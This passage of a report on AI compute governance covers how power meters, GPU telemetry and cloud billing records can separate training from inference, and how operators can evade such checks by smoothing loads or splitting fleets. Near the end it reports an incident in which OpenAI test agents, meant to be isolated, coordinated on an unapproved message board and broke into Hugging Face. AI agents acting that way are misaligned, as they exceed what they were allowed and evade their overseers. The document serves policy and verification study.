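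When servers' power draws fluctuate independently, many of the fluctuations cancel because some servers are above their average while others are below it. Suppose a site has 10,000 servers that each draw 2.8 kilowatts on average and typically fluctuate by half a kilowatt. If they fluctuate together, the site's load varies by 5 megawatts, or 18% of its 28-megawatt average. If they fluctuate independently, the total variation grows only with the square root of the number of servers. The square root of 10,000 is 100, so the site's load varies by 50 kilowatts, less than 0.2% of its average.

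Real servers are not fully independent, since many people may send requests at the same moment. *PowerSlider* (2026), a paper on serving models under power limits, combines records of requests to whole clusters with a model of GPU power. Rare bursts of requests set the peak power, and they did not average out across the servers. An inference site's power draw can therefore jump suddenly, but nothing about serving requests would make it jump once a second for five minutes.

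### Daily curves and spare power

Inference power draw rises and falls with user activity over the day. Vercellino and colleagues simulated a year of load at a 1-megawatt inference site, where it climbed after 9 a.m., fell after 10 p.m. and was lower at weekends. A single long training run doesn't need to slow down at night, so a daily cycle seems to be a simple marker of inference.

Power draw doesn't distinguish inference from training at every site. The same group simulated a 10-megawatt site where many customers run training and fine-tuning jobs, using job records from the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Its load also rose during the day, because people submitted more jobs after 8 a.m., with peaks after 4 p.m. At 60% utilization, the highest load of the year was 1.54 times the average at the training site and 1.52 times at the inference site. An observer with only hourly readings could easily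 confuse the two.

Training also comes closer to the power limit than inference does. Patel and colleagues at Microsoft, in a 2023 study cited by Vercellino and colleagues, found that training left about 3% of the available power unused at its peaks, while inference left about 21%. With 10 megawatts available, training would peak at about 9.7 megawatts and inference at about 7.9.

These figures predate today's chips and reasoning models, and *Lit Silicon* (2025) repeats the general pattern without updating the numbers. Patel's group proposed using the spare power to run about 30% more servers, and *Lit Silicon* reports that operators now commonly install more equipment than they could power at full load. An inference site that did this would peak much closer to its power limit, so the 21% figure is a poor test for an outsider, who would also need to know the limit.

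### Four detectors and where they measure

Four papers from 2026 tested detectors at different points between the chip and the grid. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used the sensors inside the GPU. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) used a probe clamped around the GPU's supply cable. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) used a similar probe to check whether a chip did only the work its operator had declared. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated a meter on the power input of a whole facility.

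| Study | Where it measures | Readings per second | Data | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Sensors inside the GPU | 1 | 1,404 runs on nine GPU models | 98.2% accuracy |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Supply cable of one GPU | 10 million | 930 five-second traces | 97% accuracy |
| Kimpson | Supply cable of one GPU | About 200,000 | 23.4 hours of recordings | All 188 undeclared training episodes found, one false alarm in 8.8 hours |
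| Kimpson and colleagues | Power input of a facility | 2 or more | Simulated five-minute traces | At least 96% of training runs found, with 1% false alarms |

In some of these tests deliberate disguise lowers the detection rate, though it can also cost the operator a good deal of extra computing.

### Inside the chip

Rahman and Tajdari used nine metrics that Nvidia GPUs report by default, including power, temperature, clock speed, memory use and data traffic. Collecting them once a second did not measurably slow the chip. A more detailed profiling tool, which other researchers had used for a similar purpose, increased running time by 1,200 to 5,300%.

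The researchers' 1,404 runs included 867 of training, 352 of inference and 185 of other work, such as scientific simulation, video processing and cryptocurrency mining. They used these runs to build a random forest, a classifier that takes a vote among hundreds of decision trees. It also worked on GPU models that were left out of its examples, with accuracy above 99% on undisguised work for each of the nine models tested this way. The classifier was less accurate when it learned from a single GPU model, especially when that model was a consumer graphics card and the test was on data center hardware.

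A classifier with 98.2% accuracy can still make many mistakes when training is rare. This one missed about 1% of training and mislabeled about 3% of other work as training. If 100 of a provider's 10,000 accelerators were training, it would correctly flag 99 of them and wrongly flag about 300 others. Watching for longer would remove random errors, but not those caused by a customer whose inference always looks like training.

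Rahman and Tajdari expect energy use to become a more important clue. Training on a piece of text takes about three times as much computation as only running the model on it, because the chip also has to calculate how each parameter should change. An operator can't easily avoid that difference. But a meter doesn't measure how much text the chip has processed, and training on one million tokens could use about as much energy as running the model on three million for users. The classifier therefore also needs patterns over time, such as how power and memory use move together.

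The larger difficulty is that the operator's own software reads the sensors and could report false values. A cloud provider can use this method to check what its customers run, because customers don't control the provider's machines. An outside inspector checking the provider would need hardware that protects the readings from tampering, and no such hardware exists yet.

### At the supply cable

Gargiulo and Kulp used a probe that belongs to the inspector, a flexible coil around the cable that measures the current from its magnetic field. The operator's software has no control over it. They recorded 17 open language models with 4 to 21 billion parameters, each during inference and three kinds of training, plus 25 other programs. That gave 510 traces of training, 170 of inference and 250 of other work. Their classifier was right 97% of the time on models that were not in its training data,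 whereas always answering "training" would have been right 55% of the time.

The clearest sign of training was the optimizer update, when the chip changes the model's parameters at the end of a training step. Memory speed limits this operation, so the chip's power signal briefly becomes quieter. Inference lacks this quiet period because it never changes the parameters. Most of the useful signal was below 20 kHz, and keeping only one reading in 256 barely lowered accuracy, so a much slower and cheaper probe would probably be enough.

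Gargiulo and Kulp ensured that each training trace contained at least one complete update. A five-second recording of a run with longer steps could miss the update. They tested only one chip, an Nvidia H200. Covering a site with 100,000 accelerators this way might take 100,000 probes, unless one probe can monitor several chips at once, which neither they nor Kimpson tested.

### Following a line that drifts

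The method of Kimpson and colleagues looks for regular power fluctuations that all the chips share, because a dip in one chip's power is lost among thousands of others at the facility's power input. Frequency analysis separates the site's power draw into slow and fast variations, and a steady shared fluctuation appears as a narrow line, for example at 0.9 Hz.

In real training runs, step times vary because each step has to wait for the slowest chip. An overheating GPU or a congested network link can slow the whole run for anything from tens of seconds to hours, so the frequency of the run's power swings drifts. In the simulations, a detector that looked for a peak at one fixed frequency found 98% of runs when the frequency was steady, but only 23% when it typically wandered by 0.4 Hz.

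To follow the line, Kimpson and colleagues cut a five-minute recording into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds. In each frame they measure how strong the signal is at 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 Hz. They divide each strength by the frame's median and take the natural logarithm, which gives a brightness of 0 for a typical frequency and about 2 for one that is seven times as strong. A path picks one frequency in each frame, and its score is:

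- Score = (sum of the brightness along the path − number of frequency steps the path moves) ÷ number of frames

The detector reports the highest score of any path. A training run with a brightness of 2 in every frame and a beat that drifts by ten steps in total would score (72 − 10) ÷ 36, or about 1.7. Inference also produces bright spots, but they are scattered, and a path that jumps from one to the next loses a point for every step. In one simulated example, the best path through an inference recording scored 0.73, below the alarm threshold of about 0.91.

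There are about 10⁴⁹ possible paths, far too many to try, so the detector extends the best partial paths one frame at a time and discards the rest. Kimpson and colleagues took this technique, Viterbi tracking, from sonar and from searches for gravitational waves.

The tracker found every simulated run when the beat's frequency varied by up to 0.4 Hz, and 96% of runs at the extreme setting of 1.5 Hz. Each simulated site also ran a few small training jobs in the background, which makes the test more realistic because few large sites run only one kind of workload. The tracker found every run even when training used only a fifth of the site's AI power.

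At a false-alarm rate of 1% per five-minute recording, a site running only inference would set off about three false alarms a day, because a day contains 288 recordings. Kimpson and colleagues avoid this by adding up the evidence from successive recordings before flagging a site. With that rule, 2,000 simulated days without a large training run produced three false alarms.

### The meter this needs

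The meter has to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. With only one reading a second, detection fell to 33%. Recording a beat properly takes more than two readings per cycle, or about 3.4 a second for the fastest beats in the search range, at 1.7 Hz. Two readings a second were enough in the simulations because beats above 1 Hz then appear at a false, lower frequency that the tracker can still follow. Many instruments filter out such false frequencies, and a meter with a sharp filter would need about 3.4 readings a second.

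Ordinary utility meters are far too slow, since one that stores a total every 15 minutes averages about 900 beats into a single number. A government using this method would have to install its own meters at each site.

All of this evidence comes from simulated data. The training half uses Ko and Zhu's model, whose settings they took from published measurements. In it, the computing phase fills 55 to 80% of each step, and power drops by about 30% between computing phases. They could compare the model with real facilities only in general terms, because companies keep detailed measurements private.

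The inference half is weaker because Kimpson and colleagues simulated it from descriptions of how servers handle requests and did not check it against recordings. If real inference has a steadier rhythm than the simulation, honest sites would set off more false alarms. The researchers tried to make the test hard by giving inference large fluctuations and by treating the site as one big server, although the combined draw of many independent servers would fluctuate less. These are reasonable precautions, but measurements from a working inference site would be more convincing.

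### Checking a declared workload

An agreement between states might require operators to declare what each chip does. Kimpson's method checks a chip against its declaration and needs no examples of training. Inspectors first record the chip's power draw while it does its permitted work, which in his test was prompt processing, token generation and idling. A program learns from these recordings and scores how unusual each later five-second window is. It raises an alarm when three of five successive windows score above a threshold.

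On the test day the monitor found all 188 episodes of undeclared training, which lasted between 5 seconds and 4 minutes, with a median delay of 3 seconds. Its false-alarm rate is uncertain because the chip was idle for all but about 28 minutes of the 8.8 hours of declared work. Kimpson calculates that the true rate during token generation could be as high as six alarms an hour. Even one alarm per chip every 8.8 hours would mean more than 1,100 an hour at a site with 10,000 chips.

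An alarm from this monitor also means that the work is undeclared, which may have nothing to do with training. The monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time when the chip ran scientific calculations and other non-AI programs.

The method learns what normal work looks like from one set of recordings and sets its threshold from another, and it depends on both being complete. When Kimpson left prompt processing out of the learning set, the monitor flagged all of it, which inspectors would notice at once. The monitor failed much more seriously when the learning set contained only token generation but the recordings used to set the threshold included idle periods. The threshold rose so far that the monitor missed all 188 episodes and raised no false alarms, so it would have seemed to an inspector to be working perfectly.

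Inspectors can catch this failure by running a known training job and checking that the alarm goes off. A monitor that passes could still miss training that looks more like the declared work. The recordings should also cover several days, because a check based on short recordings from a single day flagged 29% of the same work on other days. Kimpson tested one small model on one chip. A commercial provider that runs dozens of models and replaces them often would have to keep a much longer declaration up to date.

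### Lookalikes and smoothed loads

Other programs, and the chips themselves, can produce a periodic power signal like that of training. Kimpson and colleagues mention looping scientific programs, regular streams of automated requests, and bulk inference jobs that process large batches in step. They also measured an A100 whose power management produced a spectral line between 0.31 and 0.45 Hz whenever its load varied. Across thousands of separate chips, these lines should mostly cancel, as the fluctuations of independent servers do. For the other sources, Kimpson and colleagues suggest keeping a list of known lines for each site, as gravitational-wave researchers do for their instruments, but compiling one requires access to the building.

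Of the workloads that can be mistaken for training, prompt processing matters most for inference. Gargiulo and Kulp published two versions of their classifier, one of which they also trained on recordings of disguised training. Kimpson applied both to his recordings of ordinary prompt processing. The version with the extra recordings labeled every window as training, while the other mislabeled only 2.4% of windows. Some providers process prompts on dedicated servers, and a regulator using the version with the extra recordings might accuse them of training on all of those servers.

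Smoothing the power draw of training can make it look like inference. Grid operators dislike loads that pulse, and *EasyRider* reports that instability from training has led to the rejection of some new data center projects, so data center operators have good reasons to flatten the load. The power supply that *EasyRider* proposes would spread a rack's sudden 80% drop in power over tens of seconds. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) describes a small program that runs on the accelerators and draws up to 800 watts to even out the swings. It reports that the program "completely mitigated" the pulses from training across a large cluster.

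If batteries or other storage smooth the power draw, an inspector can install the meter between the storage and the chips, where the load still pulses. Kimpson and colleagues add that a meter on the storage would also work, since the storage has to charge and discharge in time with the pulses. Moving the meter doesn't help against software that changes what the chips draw, but enough of the pulse may remain to detect. In simulations, the tracker still found every run when the chips' power dropped much less between computing phases, though Kimpson and colleagues have not confirmed this with recordings from a real facility. As more sites adopt smoothing to satisfy their utilities, metering at the grid connection will probably become less useful for detecting training.

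Some training runs are also outside the tracker's range. Power swings that repeat every ten seconds have a frequency of 0.1 Hz, well below the 0.3 Hz where the search begins. Kimpson and colleagues say the search could start lower if each frame were longer.

The absence of a periodic training signal in a site's power draw is weak evidence of inference, because a cryptocurrency mine or an ordinary cloud data center may not have one either. Confirming that a site runs inference requires measurements at the chips, or at least some other sign, such as a load that follows user activity through the day.

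### Reinforcement learning

Training now includes a lot of inference. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the developer updates the parameters to make successful attempts more likely. Producing the attempts is inference and involves the same prompt processing and token generation as answering a customer. Only the parameter updates have the synchronized steps of ordinary training.

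A developer might use 100 megawatts for reinforcement learning, with 80 megawatts generating attempts and 20 adjusting the model. A perfect classifier on every chip would classify 80% of the power use as inference, even though all of it serves training. A facility meter would record regular power swings from only the 20 megawatts. If the developer put the two parts in different buildings, the one generating attempts would look like a commercial inference site.

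Its daily load curve might distinguish it, because generating attempts doesn't depend on when people are awake. But a provider that fills its quiet hours with bulk jobs could have the same flat load, and the detector studies offer little help because they concentrate on ordinary training and fine-tuning. The mix also affects estimates of inference's electricity use. The 80 megawatts would count as inference if classified by what the chips do, but as training if classified by purpose. Analysts with complete data could therefore report very different shares for the same company.

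*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that the distinction between training and inference may stop being a reliable boundary for rules that restrict training but not inference. Classifiers can currently separate the two workloads because their patterns differ, but the paper expects that these patterns may converge.

### How much computing, and whose

Correctly identifying a chip's work as inference or training does not reveal how much computation the chip has done. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much hidden computation a power record cannot rule out, even with a perfect meter. For Nvidia's A100, the upper limit was 116% of the machine's full-speed output in the number format the operator declared. The figure can exceed 100% because the hidden work could use a faster format. Power is a weak limit because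 the energy per operation also varies with the data and the chip's voltage, which a meter outside the chip does not record. The limit fell to 5.9% in the most restricted case, in which inspectors could rerun the declared work, among other measures. Both figures assume that the declared work took place.

Labeling a workload as inference doesn't identify the user. A public chatbot, a company's internal coding agents, a government's translation service and a model that someone runs without authorization all process prompts and generate tokens. Gargiulo and Kulp put 17 models into one inference class, and their classifier did well partly because those models are so similar.

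A close enough probe might still reveal something about the model. Maia and colleagues showed in 2022 that the magnetic field around a GPU's power cable can reveal the structure of a neural network, as Rahman and Tajdari note. But thousands of customers may use the same open model, so its structure would not show which of them sent the requests. Identifying the customer requires the provider's records of who rented the chips.

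## Cloud billing and usage records

To charge for its accelerators, a cloud provider has to record who rented them. Its billing records therefore include the name the customer gave, which satellite images and power meters can't supply. How much the records reveal about the computing depends on whether the customer rents chips or buys a model's output.

### Hours and tokens

When a customer rents accelerators, the provider records the account, the payer, the type and number of servers, the region, and the start and stop times. The bill multiplies hours by a price and usually adds charges for storage and for data that leaves the provider's network. An account that rents 64 servers, each with eight H200s, for 30 days is billed for 368,640 accelerator-hours, or about $1.1 million at an illustrative price of $3 per accelerator-hour. The customer pays the same if the servers sit idle, so the record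 measures rented capacity. Large customers often reserve capacity for a year or more and pay for it whether or not they start the servers.

Network charges do little to distinguish inference from training. At 60% utilization and the speed Nvidia reported for DeepSeek-R1, those 512 accelerators would generate about 171,000 tokens a second, or roughly 2 terabytes of text a month. A customer that trained a 70-billion-parameter model and downloaded 14 copies of it would transfer about as much data. The number of different addresses that exchange data with the servers is a better clue, because a public service has many users, but that number would be low if the company routed all its users' requests through one machine.

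A provider that sells access to a model by the token has a much better record of use. Each request adds an entry with the account, the model, the time and the number of input, cached and output tokens. The provider can add up the token counts to get a customer's exact consumption for any day, without needing the text. The breakdown by token type matters because an output token takes far more energy than a cached input token.

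| Record | What it shows about use | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Card or bank payment | Payer, amount and date | Whether the money bought chips, tokens or storage |
| Account details | Who opened the account | Whether that person is the real user |
| Rental hours | The most computing the customer could have done, and where | Whether the chips were busy, and with what |
| Network traffic | How much data left, and for which addresses | Whether the chips trained a model or ran one |
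| Token log | Tokens by account, model and time | The purpose, and the people behind the account |
| Flat monthly subscription | The number of paying users | How much each of them uses |

Cloud providers can read the sensors in the chips they rent out, which helps distinguish training from inference, but the bill doesn't include those readings.

### Who else can see the records

A payment firm knows that one company paid another $1.1 million, which could be for 512 accelerators for a month or a lot of storage. An auditor checks samples of invoices and contracts to confirm that the revenue is real, and has little reason to ask what the customer computed. When a customer buys cloud capacity through a reseller, the reseller knows who the customer is, but the original provider may not.

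Investigators in the United States can subpoena a customer's name, address, means of payment and connection times, but they generally need a warrant for content. These powers suit cases where someone already suspects an account, and they fail if nobody collected the information. *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), a proposed rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, states that foreign resellers might not track who their customers are, in which case a subpoena would obtain little. A government that wants the same facts about every large customer needs a rule requiring providers to collect them.

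### The customer-identification proposal

The United States has been trying since January 2021 to write a rule requiring cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers. An executive order that month told the Commerce Department to propose the rule, and the department received 21 comments after asking for them that September. Respondents said that providers collected no uniform set of data before opening an account, though they normally required an email address and a payment method. Some doubted that identity checks would work, because capable attackers would get around them.

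A second order, in October 2023, added AI. The Bureau of Industry and Security's January 2024 proposal would have required providers to verify foreign customers, make their foreign resellers do the same, and report any foreign customer that trained a large AI model that could help in cyberattacks. It would not have required such reports for inference. The department could also have restricted accounts from particular countries or people, and some respondents warned that this threat would drive foreign customers to providers outside the United States.

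Providers objected to the cost and to having to judge what their customers were doing. The i2Coalition, an industry group, asked in *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024) that providers be allowed to rely on customers' own certifications about their AI models. That would cost providers little, but the record would contain only what the customer chose to declare. President Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025. Two months later, the AGORA database of AI policy documents still listed the rule as proposed in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*.

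### Controls on remote access

US export controls restrict the sale of advanced chips to China, but for years they did not cover Chinese companies that rented the same chips in other countries. According to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security concluded in 2009 that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to its regulations, and confirmed this in 2014.

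Chinese companies used the gap. Telepolis's *USA przykręcają śrubę Chinom. To ich zaboli*, a Polish report citing the Wall Street Journal, says that the Shanghai startup INF Tech gained access to about 2,300 Nvidia chips in Indonesia, in 32 racks, under a deal worth up to $100 million. The Indonesian operator bought the chips only after finding the Chinese customer. A sales record would have listed the Indonesian owner, and only the rental contract would have identified INF Tech.

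The Remote Access Security Act would give the bureau clear authority over such rentals. A first version stalled in the Senate in 2024, and the House passed a new one by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, according to Mondaq's *House passes Remote Access Security Act*. According to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026), the bill covers a foreign person who uses a controlled item over a network from a different location. The bill leaves the choice of countries, chips and uses to later regulations. IAPS's policy brief *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* argues that the Senate text defines cloud infrastructure services too narrowly. The bill was still not law in early December 2026, and The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* reported that several lawmakers wanted to attach it and related proposals to the annual defense bill.

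In January 2026, without waiting for Congress, the bureau issued a rule that lets exporters apply to sell Nvidia H200s and similar chips to buyers in China (Federal Register, 2026). The buyer must screen remote users, and the application must list any with links to China, Russia, Iran or five other countries. The receiving site must also limit the computing it rents out, and the rule mentions both training and inference.

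A much broader rule took effect on November 19, 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a license to supply advanced chips to a data center that will provide "a significant volume of computing power" to companies based in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, including China. Recommendation systems for shops and social media are exempt.

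National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), the bureau's measure of chip speed. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a calculation that this equals about 750 H100s. These would need roughly a megawatt, and satellite searches tend to miss sites that small. They could generate roughly 20 to 110 billion tokens a day. INF Tech's chips would total about seven times the threshold.

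The rule also creates records because, according to National Law Review, the bureau expects exporters to obtain and keep evidence of a data center's customer checks, including who directly or indirectly owns each customer. If the data center can't or won't provide enough information, the exporter has to resolve that before shipping. A data center that was already serving such customers has 90 days to obtain a license.

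The rule's legal basis is uncertain. Senator McCormick's office (2025) published a statement by the bill's sponsors that the bureau "has no authority to require a license" for remote access under current law. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the bureau had asked Congress for the new act, apparently because it thought it needed one. The rule concerns hardware sent abroad, so it does not seem to cover a Chinese company that rents from a data center in the United States, although the 2024 proposal would have covered that customer.

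| Measure | What the provider would have to know | Does it cover inference? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer-identification proposal, 2024 | Identity of foreign customers, and of resellers' customers | Identity checks yes, reports no | Not final by March 2025 |
| H200 rule, January 2026 | Remote users with links to eight countries | Yes | In force |
| Remote Access Security Act | Left to later regulations | Left to later regulations | Passed the House only, as of early December 2026 |
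| Remote-access rule, November 2026 | Who owns each customer, and how much computing it gets | Yes, above about 750 H100s | In force, open to comment until January 19, 2027 |

### Why providers are well placed to do the accounting

The academic case for using these records starts with *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), which proposes that governments regulate AI partly through the companies that supply its computing. Providers would secure AI systems, keep records, verify what customers do and enforce rules. Relatively few companies rent out large numbers of accelerators, and they already have each customer's account details and rental hours. Unlike analysts working from satellite images, they can also cut off a customer's access.

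One method it considers is compute accounting, which adds up how much computation a customer could have done. The customer with 512 H200s could have performed at most about 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations in its month, counting each chip at its peak 8-bit speed. The 2023 executive order set its reporting threshold for training at 10²⁶ operations. The provider could therefore show from the bill, without looking at any code or data, that the customer had used less than 3% of that amount.

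The same calculation is less conclusive for inference, because there is no minimum scale for running a model, but it does give an upper limit. At the H200 speed above, the customer could have produced at most about 25 billion tokens a day, which would rule out a service the size of ChatGPT but not a smaller one.

Scher and Thiergart extend the method to agreements between states. A data center would keep a registry of what its chips did, and a verifier would check part of it by rerunning some of the work on trusted machines. The operator would have to show that the unverified chip-hours were too few to violate the agreement. At a site with 10,000 accelerators, a 30-day month has 7.2 million chip-hours. If the verifier confirmed 95% of them, the other 360,000 would equal 500 accelerators running all month, which is too few for a very large training run but enough to serve many users.

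*Verifying International Agreements on AI* divides verification into checking that declared uses of computing follow the rules and checking that there are no undeclared ones. Its approach relies on independent evidence, such as devices that record traffic between chips, instead of the operator's word. It considers whistleblower programs and interviews close to ready, but says that states could probably evade the technical checks until more research is done. It covers only uses of thousands of chips for several months, partly to avoid intruding on smaller customers, so many inference services would fall outside its scope.

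### Where the accounting fails

Customers have good reasons to object to their provider inspecting their usage. A hospital's prompts may contain patient records, and a competitor could learn a lot from a company's daily token counts. Comments on the American proposal repeatedly raised European data-protection law. Counting hours is much less intrusive than reading prompts, and it would still work on hardware that encrypts customers' data so that the provider can't read it. But hour counts don't show what customers are using the hardware for.

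Resale hides the user more completely, because a provider that rents 1,000 accelerators to a reseller with 50 customers has only one account in its own records. The November rule covers computing supplied through intermediaries, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that operators may need to learn about "their customers' customers", which existing contracts may not let them do. Each extra reseller is another company that has to ask who its customers are, record the answers and report them truthfully.

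A customer can also spread its use over many accounts. Ten rentals of 80 H100s from ten unrelated providers would total 800, more than the November threshold, but each provider would see only a tenth of that. The rule adds up capacity across "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes as sites networked to share work as a unified whole. Ten separate companies wouldn't normally fit that description. A government that held all ten providers' records could add up the rentals only if ownership checks had traced the accounts to the same parent company.

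Private rules may use a different measure. NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule* reports that Nvidia will no longer sell to buyers that rent more than half of their GPUs to Chinese companies. An operator with 10,000 H100s could rent 4,900 to Chinese customers and still comply with Nvidia's rule, even though that is more than six times the government's threshold.

Providers outside American control are harder to reach. The November rule can threaten a foreign data center's supply of American chips, which gives a company that wants to expand a strong incentive to comply. It gives much less leverage over a company that uses Huawei's chips or already has all the hardware it needs.

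A company that uses its own chips has no customer for billing records to identify. The five American companies that own most of the world's AI computing capacity rent some of it out and use the rest for their own products and research. Google surely tracks the cost of the computing its search engine uses, but it doesn't bill itself with an invoice that an outsider could subpoena.

### Stolen accounts and the time to discovery

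Cloud fraud tests how quickly providers and customers notice unauthorized computing. Cryptocurrency mining is the familiar case because it turns stolen computing directly into money. Google's *Threat Horizons* (2021) examined 50 recently compromised machines on its cloud and found that attackers had used 86% of them for mining. In 58% of the cases where Google could reconstruct the sequence, the mining software was on the machine within 22 seconds of the break-in. No human reviewer could have stopped it in that time, so the practical question is how long the mining continues.

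General figures for intrusions suggest that discovery takes days or weeks. Mandiant, a Google-owned security company, reported a median of 11 days between break-in and discovery in the cases it investigated in 2024. Those cases include many kinds of attack, and victims may notice cryptocurrency mining sooner because it raises their bills. A customer that checks only its monthly invoice could take a month to notice, while one with a daily spending alert might notice within a day.

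Thieves now also use stolen cloud credentials to run commercial AI models. The security company Sysdig described such an attack in 2024 and calculated that it could cost the victim up to $46,000 a day. The provider's token log would have accurate counts but list the victim as the user. If the victim already uses AI heavily, this theft is harder to recognize than cryptocurrency mining because the thieves' requests look like the victim's own.

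Some fraud involves no stolen account. US prosecutors charged a man with obtaining more than $3.5 million of computing from two cloud providers between January and August 2021, using several names and company affiliations, and mining nearly $1 million of cryptocurrency with it. He pleaded guilty in 2024. The scheme lasted months even though the providers had account details, usage records and unpaid bills. An identity check would have made it harder, but the case suggests that a provider may accept a plausible explanation for heavy use from a customer who seems promising.

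In each of these cases, a victim eventually sees a bill, but when a company uses a model it runs itself, nobody outside the company receives one.

### Agents inside the laboratories

AI companies use their own models to write code, run experiments and test other models. If a company rents the chips for this work, its cloud provider bills it for the hours but has no log of the tokens. If the company owns the chips, there is no rental record either.

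Anthropic stated in September 2026 that about 30,000 agents ran at once on its main internal platform. Their share of the company's computing can only be estimated roughly. In Zeke Hausfather's logs of his own coding agents, the agents used about 13 watt-hours per 1,000 tokens written, including the energy for rereading earlier work. Assuming an agent wrote 20 tokens a second on average, it would draw about a kilowatt, roughly the power of one H100-equivalent. At 5 to 50 tokens a second, it would draw 0.24 to 2.4 kilowatts.

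| | Anthropic's internal agents | OpenAI agents in the Hugging Face incident |
|---|---|---|
| Number of agents | About 30,000 | About 1,200 |
| Estimated power | 29 MW (7 to 72) | 1.2 MW (0.3 to 2.9) |
| Company capacity for comparison | Over 1,000 MW, from one supply agreement | About 1,900 MW in 2025 |
| Share of that capacity | About 3% or less (up to 7%) | About 0.06% (up to 0.15%) |

Anthropic's capacity figure is the amount that its October 2025 agreement with Google was due to bring online in 2026. Anthropic also uses Amazon's chips, so the true share is probably smaller. The count of 30,000 agents also excludes any that run on other internal platforms. OpenAI's figure is the one its chief financial officer gave for 2025, and its capacity has presumably grown since.

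Even the larger of these workloads is too small for an outsider to detect, because 3% is well within the error of outside estimates of a site's power. The agents' power use would also look like that of any other inference, and their tokens would not appear in any customer's account.

The Hugging Face incident shows that a company can miss such activity too. In July 2026, some agents that OpenAI was running in a test of their hacking abilities broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reports that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unapproved message board, and that about 700 joined the attack.

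The attack ran from July 11 to 13. Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16, and on July 20 OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out. OpenAI owned the models, had started the test and could read the agents' logs. METR could later count the agents and their messages, so the evidence existed inside the company during the attack.

Better accounting of computing might not have helped. OpenAI had authorized the test, so the agents' use of accelerators would have looked legitimate in any internal ledger, even though what they did with them was unauthorized. The agents used about 1,200 H100-equivalents by the middle estimate, more than the 750 that would require a license if a data center abroad supplied them to a Chinese company. No comparable threshold applied to OpenAI's use of its own models.

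## Rules that require operators to report power or compute

In October 2023, President Biden issued an executive order directing the US Commerce Department to collect reports from anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large enough cluster of AI chips, regardless of who used it. The reports would cover the cluster's existence, location and computing power. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government demand information from industry.

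### The cluster test

Until Commerce wrote its own definition, a cluster was large enough if it met three conditions:

- Its machines stood together in a single data center.
- A network faster than 100 gigabits per second connected them.
- Its theoretical maximum speed for training AI was 10²⁰ integer or floating-point operations per second.

The speed condition corresponds to about 50,500 H100s in 8-bit arithmetic and 101,000 in 16-bit arithmetic, where the chip is half as fast. The order did not say which format to use. The November 2026 export rule avoids this problem by using total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each operation.

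With their servers, 50,500 H100s need 64 megawatts of IT power, or 77 to 90 megawatts for the whole facility. Newer chips reach the same speed with less power. Epoch AI estimates that Google's third building in Omaha uses 0.7 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, which would put the threshold at about 35 megawatts. The ratio it projects for the fifth building would put it at 10 megawatts. A threshold fixed in operations per second therefore covers buildings that use less and less power as chips improve.

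In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a permanent version of the reporting requirement, separate from its January proposal on identifying cloud customers. Companies would have had to report every quarter if they had such a cluster or planned to have one within six months. The proposal kept the speed threshold at 10²⁰ operations per second and raised the network threshold to 300 gigabits per second. A training run of more than 10²⁶ operations would also have required a report. President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, before the bureau finalized the proposal.

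### How a large inference fleet stays below the line

The conditions describe a machine for training. A company that split one up to avoid reporting would have had to accept slower training, but an inference provider can divide its servers among many sites with little loss of performance.

A provider with 500,000 H100-equivalents split evenly among sites in 20 cities would have 25,000 at each site, with a combined speed of 4.9 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, just under half the threshold. It would report nothing, despite having ten times the computing power that would trigger a report at a single site. At 0.8 to 1.3 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, each site would need 20 to 33 megawatts of IT power. Together the sites could generate roughly 15 to 75 trillion tokens a day, a range that includes customers' direct use of Google's models in October 2026.

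The network condition gives providers a second way to avoid reporting. A provider could put 200,000 accelerators in one building, connect its 72-accelerator racks at 100 gigabits per second or less, and argue that it had thousands of small clusters. The slow connections would reduce performance if the provider processed prompts on one group of servers and generated tokens on another, since the first group has to send large intermediate results to the second.

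Even for a cluster that met all three conditions, the report would have revealed little about inference. The owner of 60,000 H100s would have reported the same location and speed whether the chips were training a model, answering customers or sitting idle. The order also required companies to report on their most powerful models, but that requirement depended on the computation used in training, not on how many people used the model.

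### AI laws in force in late 2026

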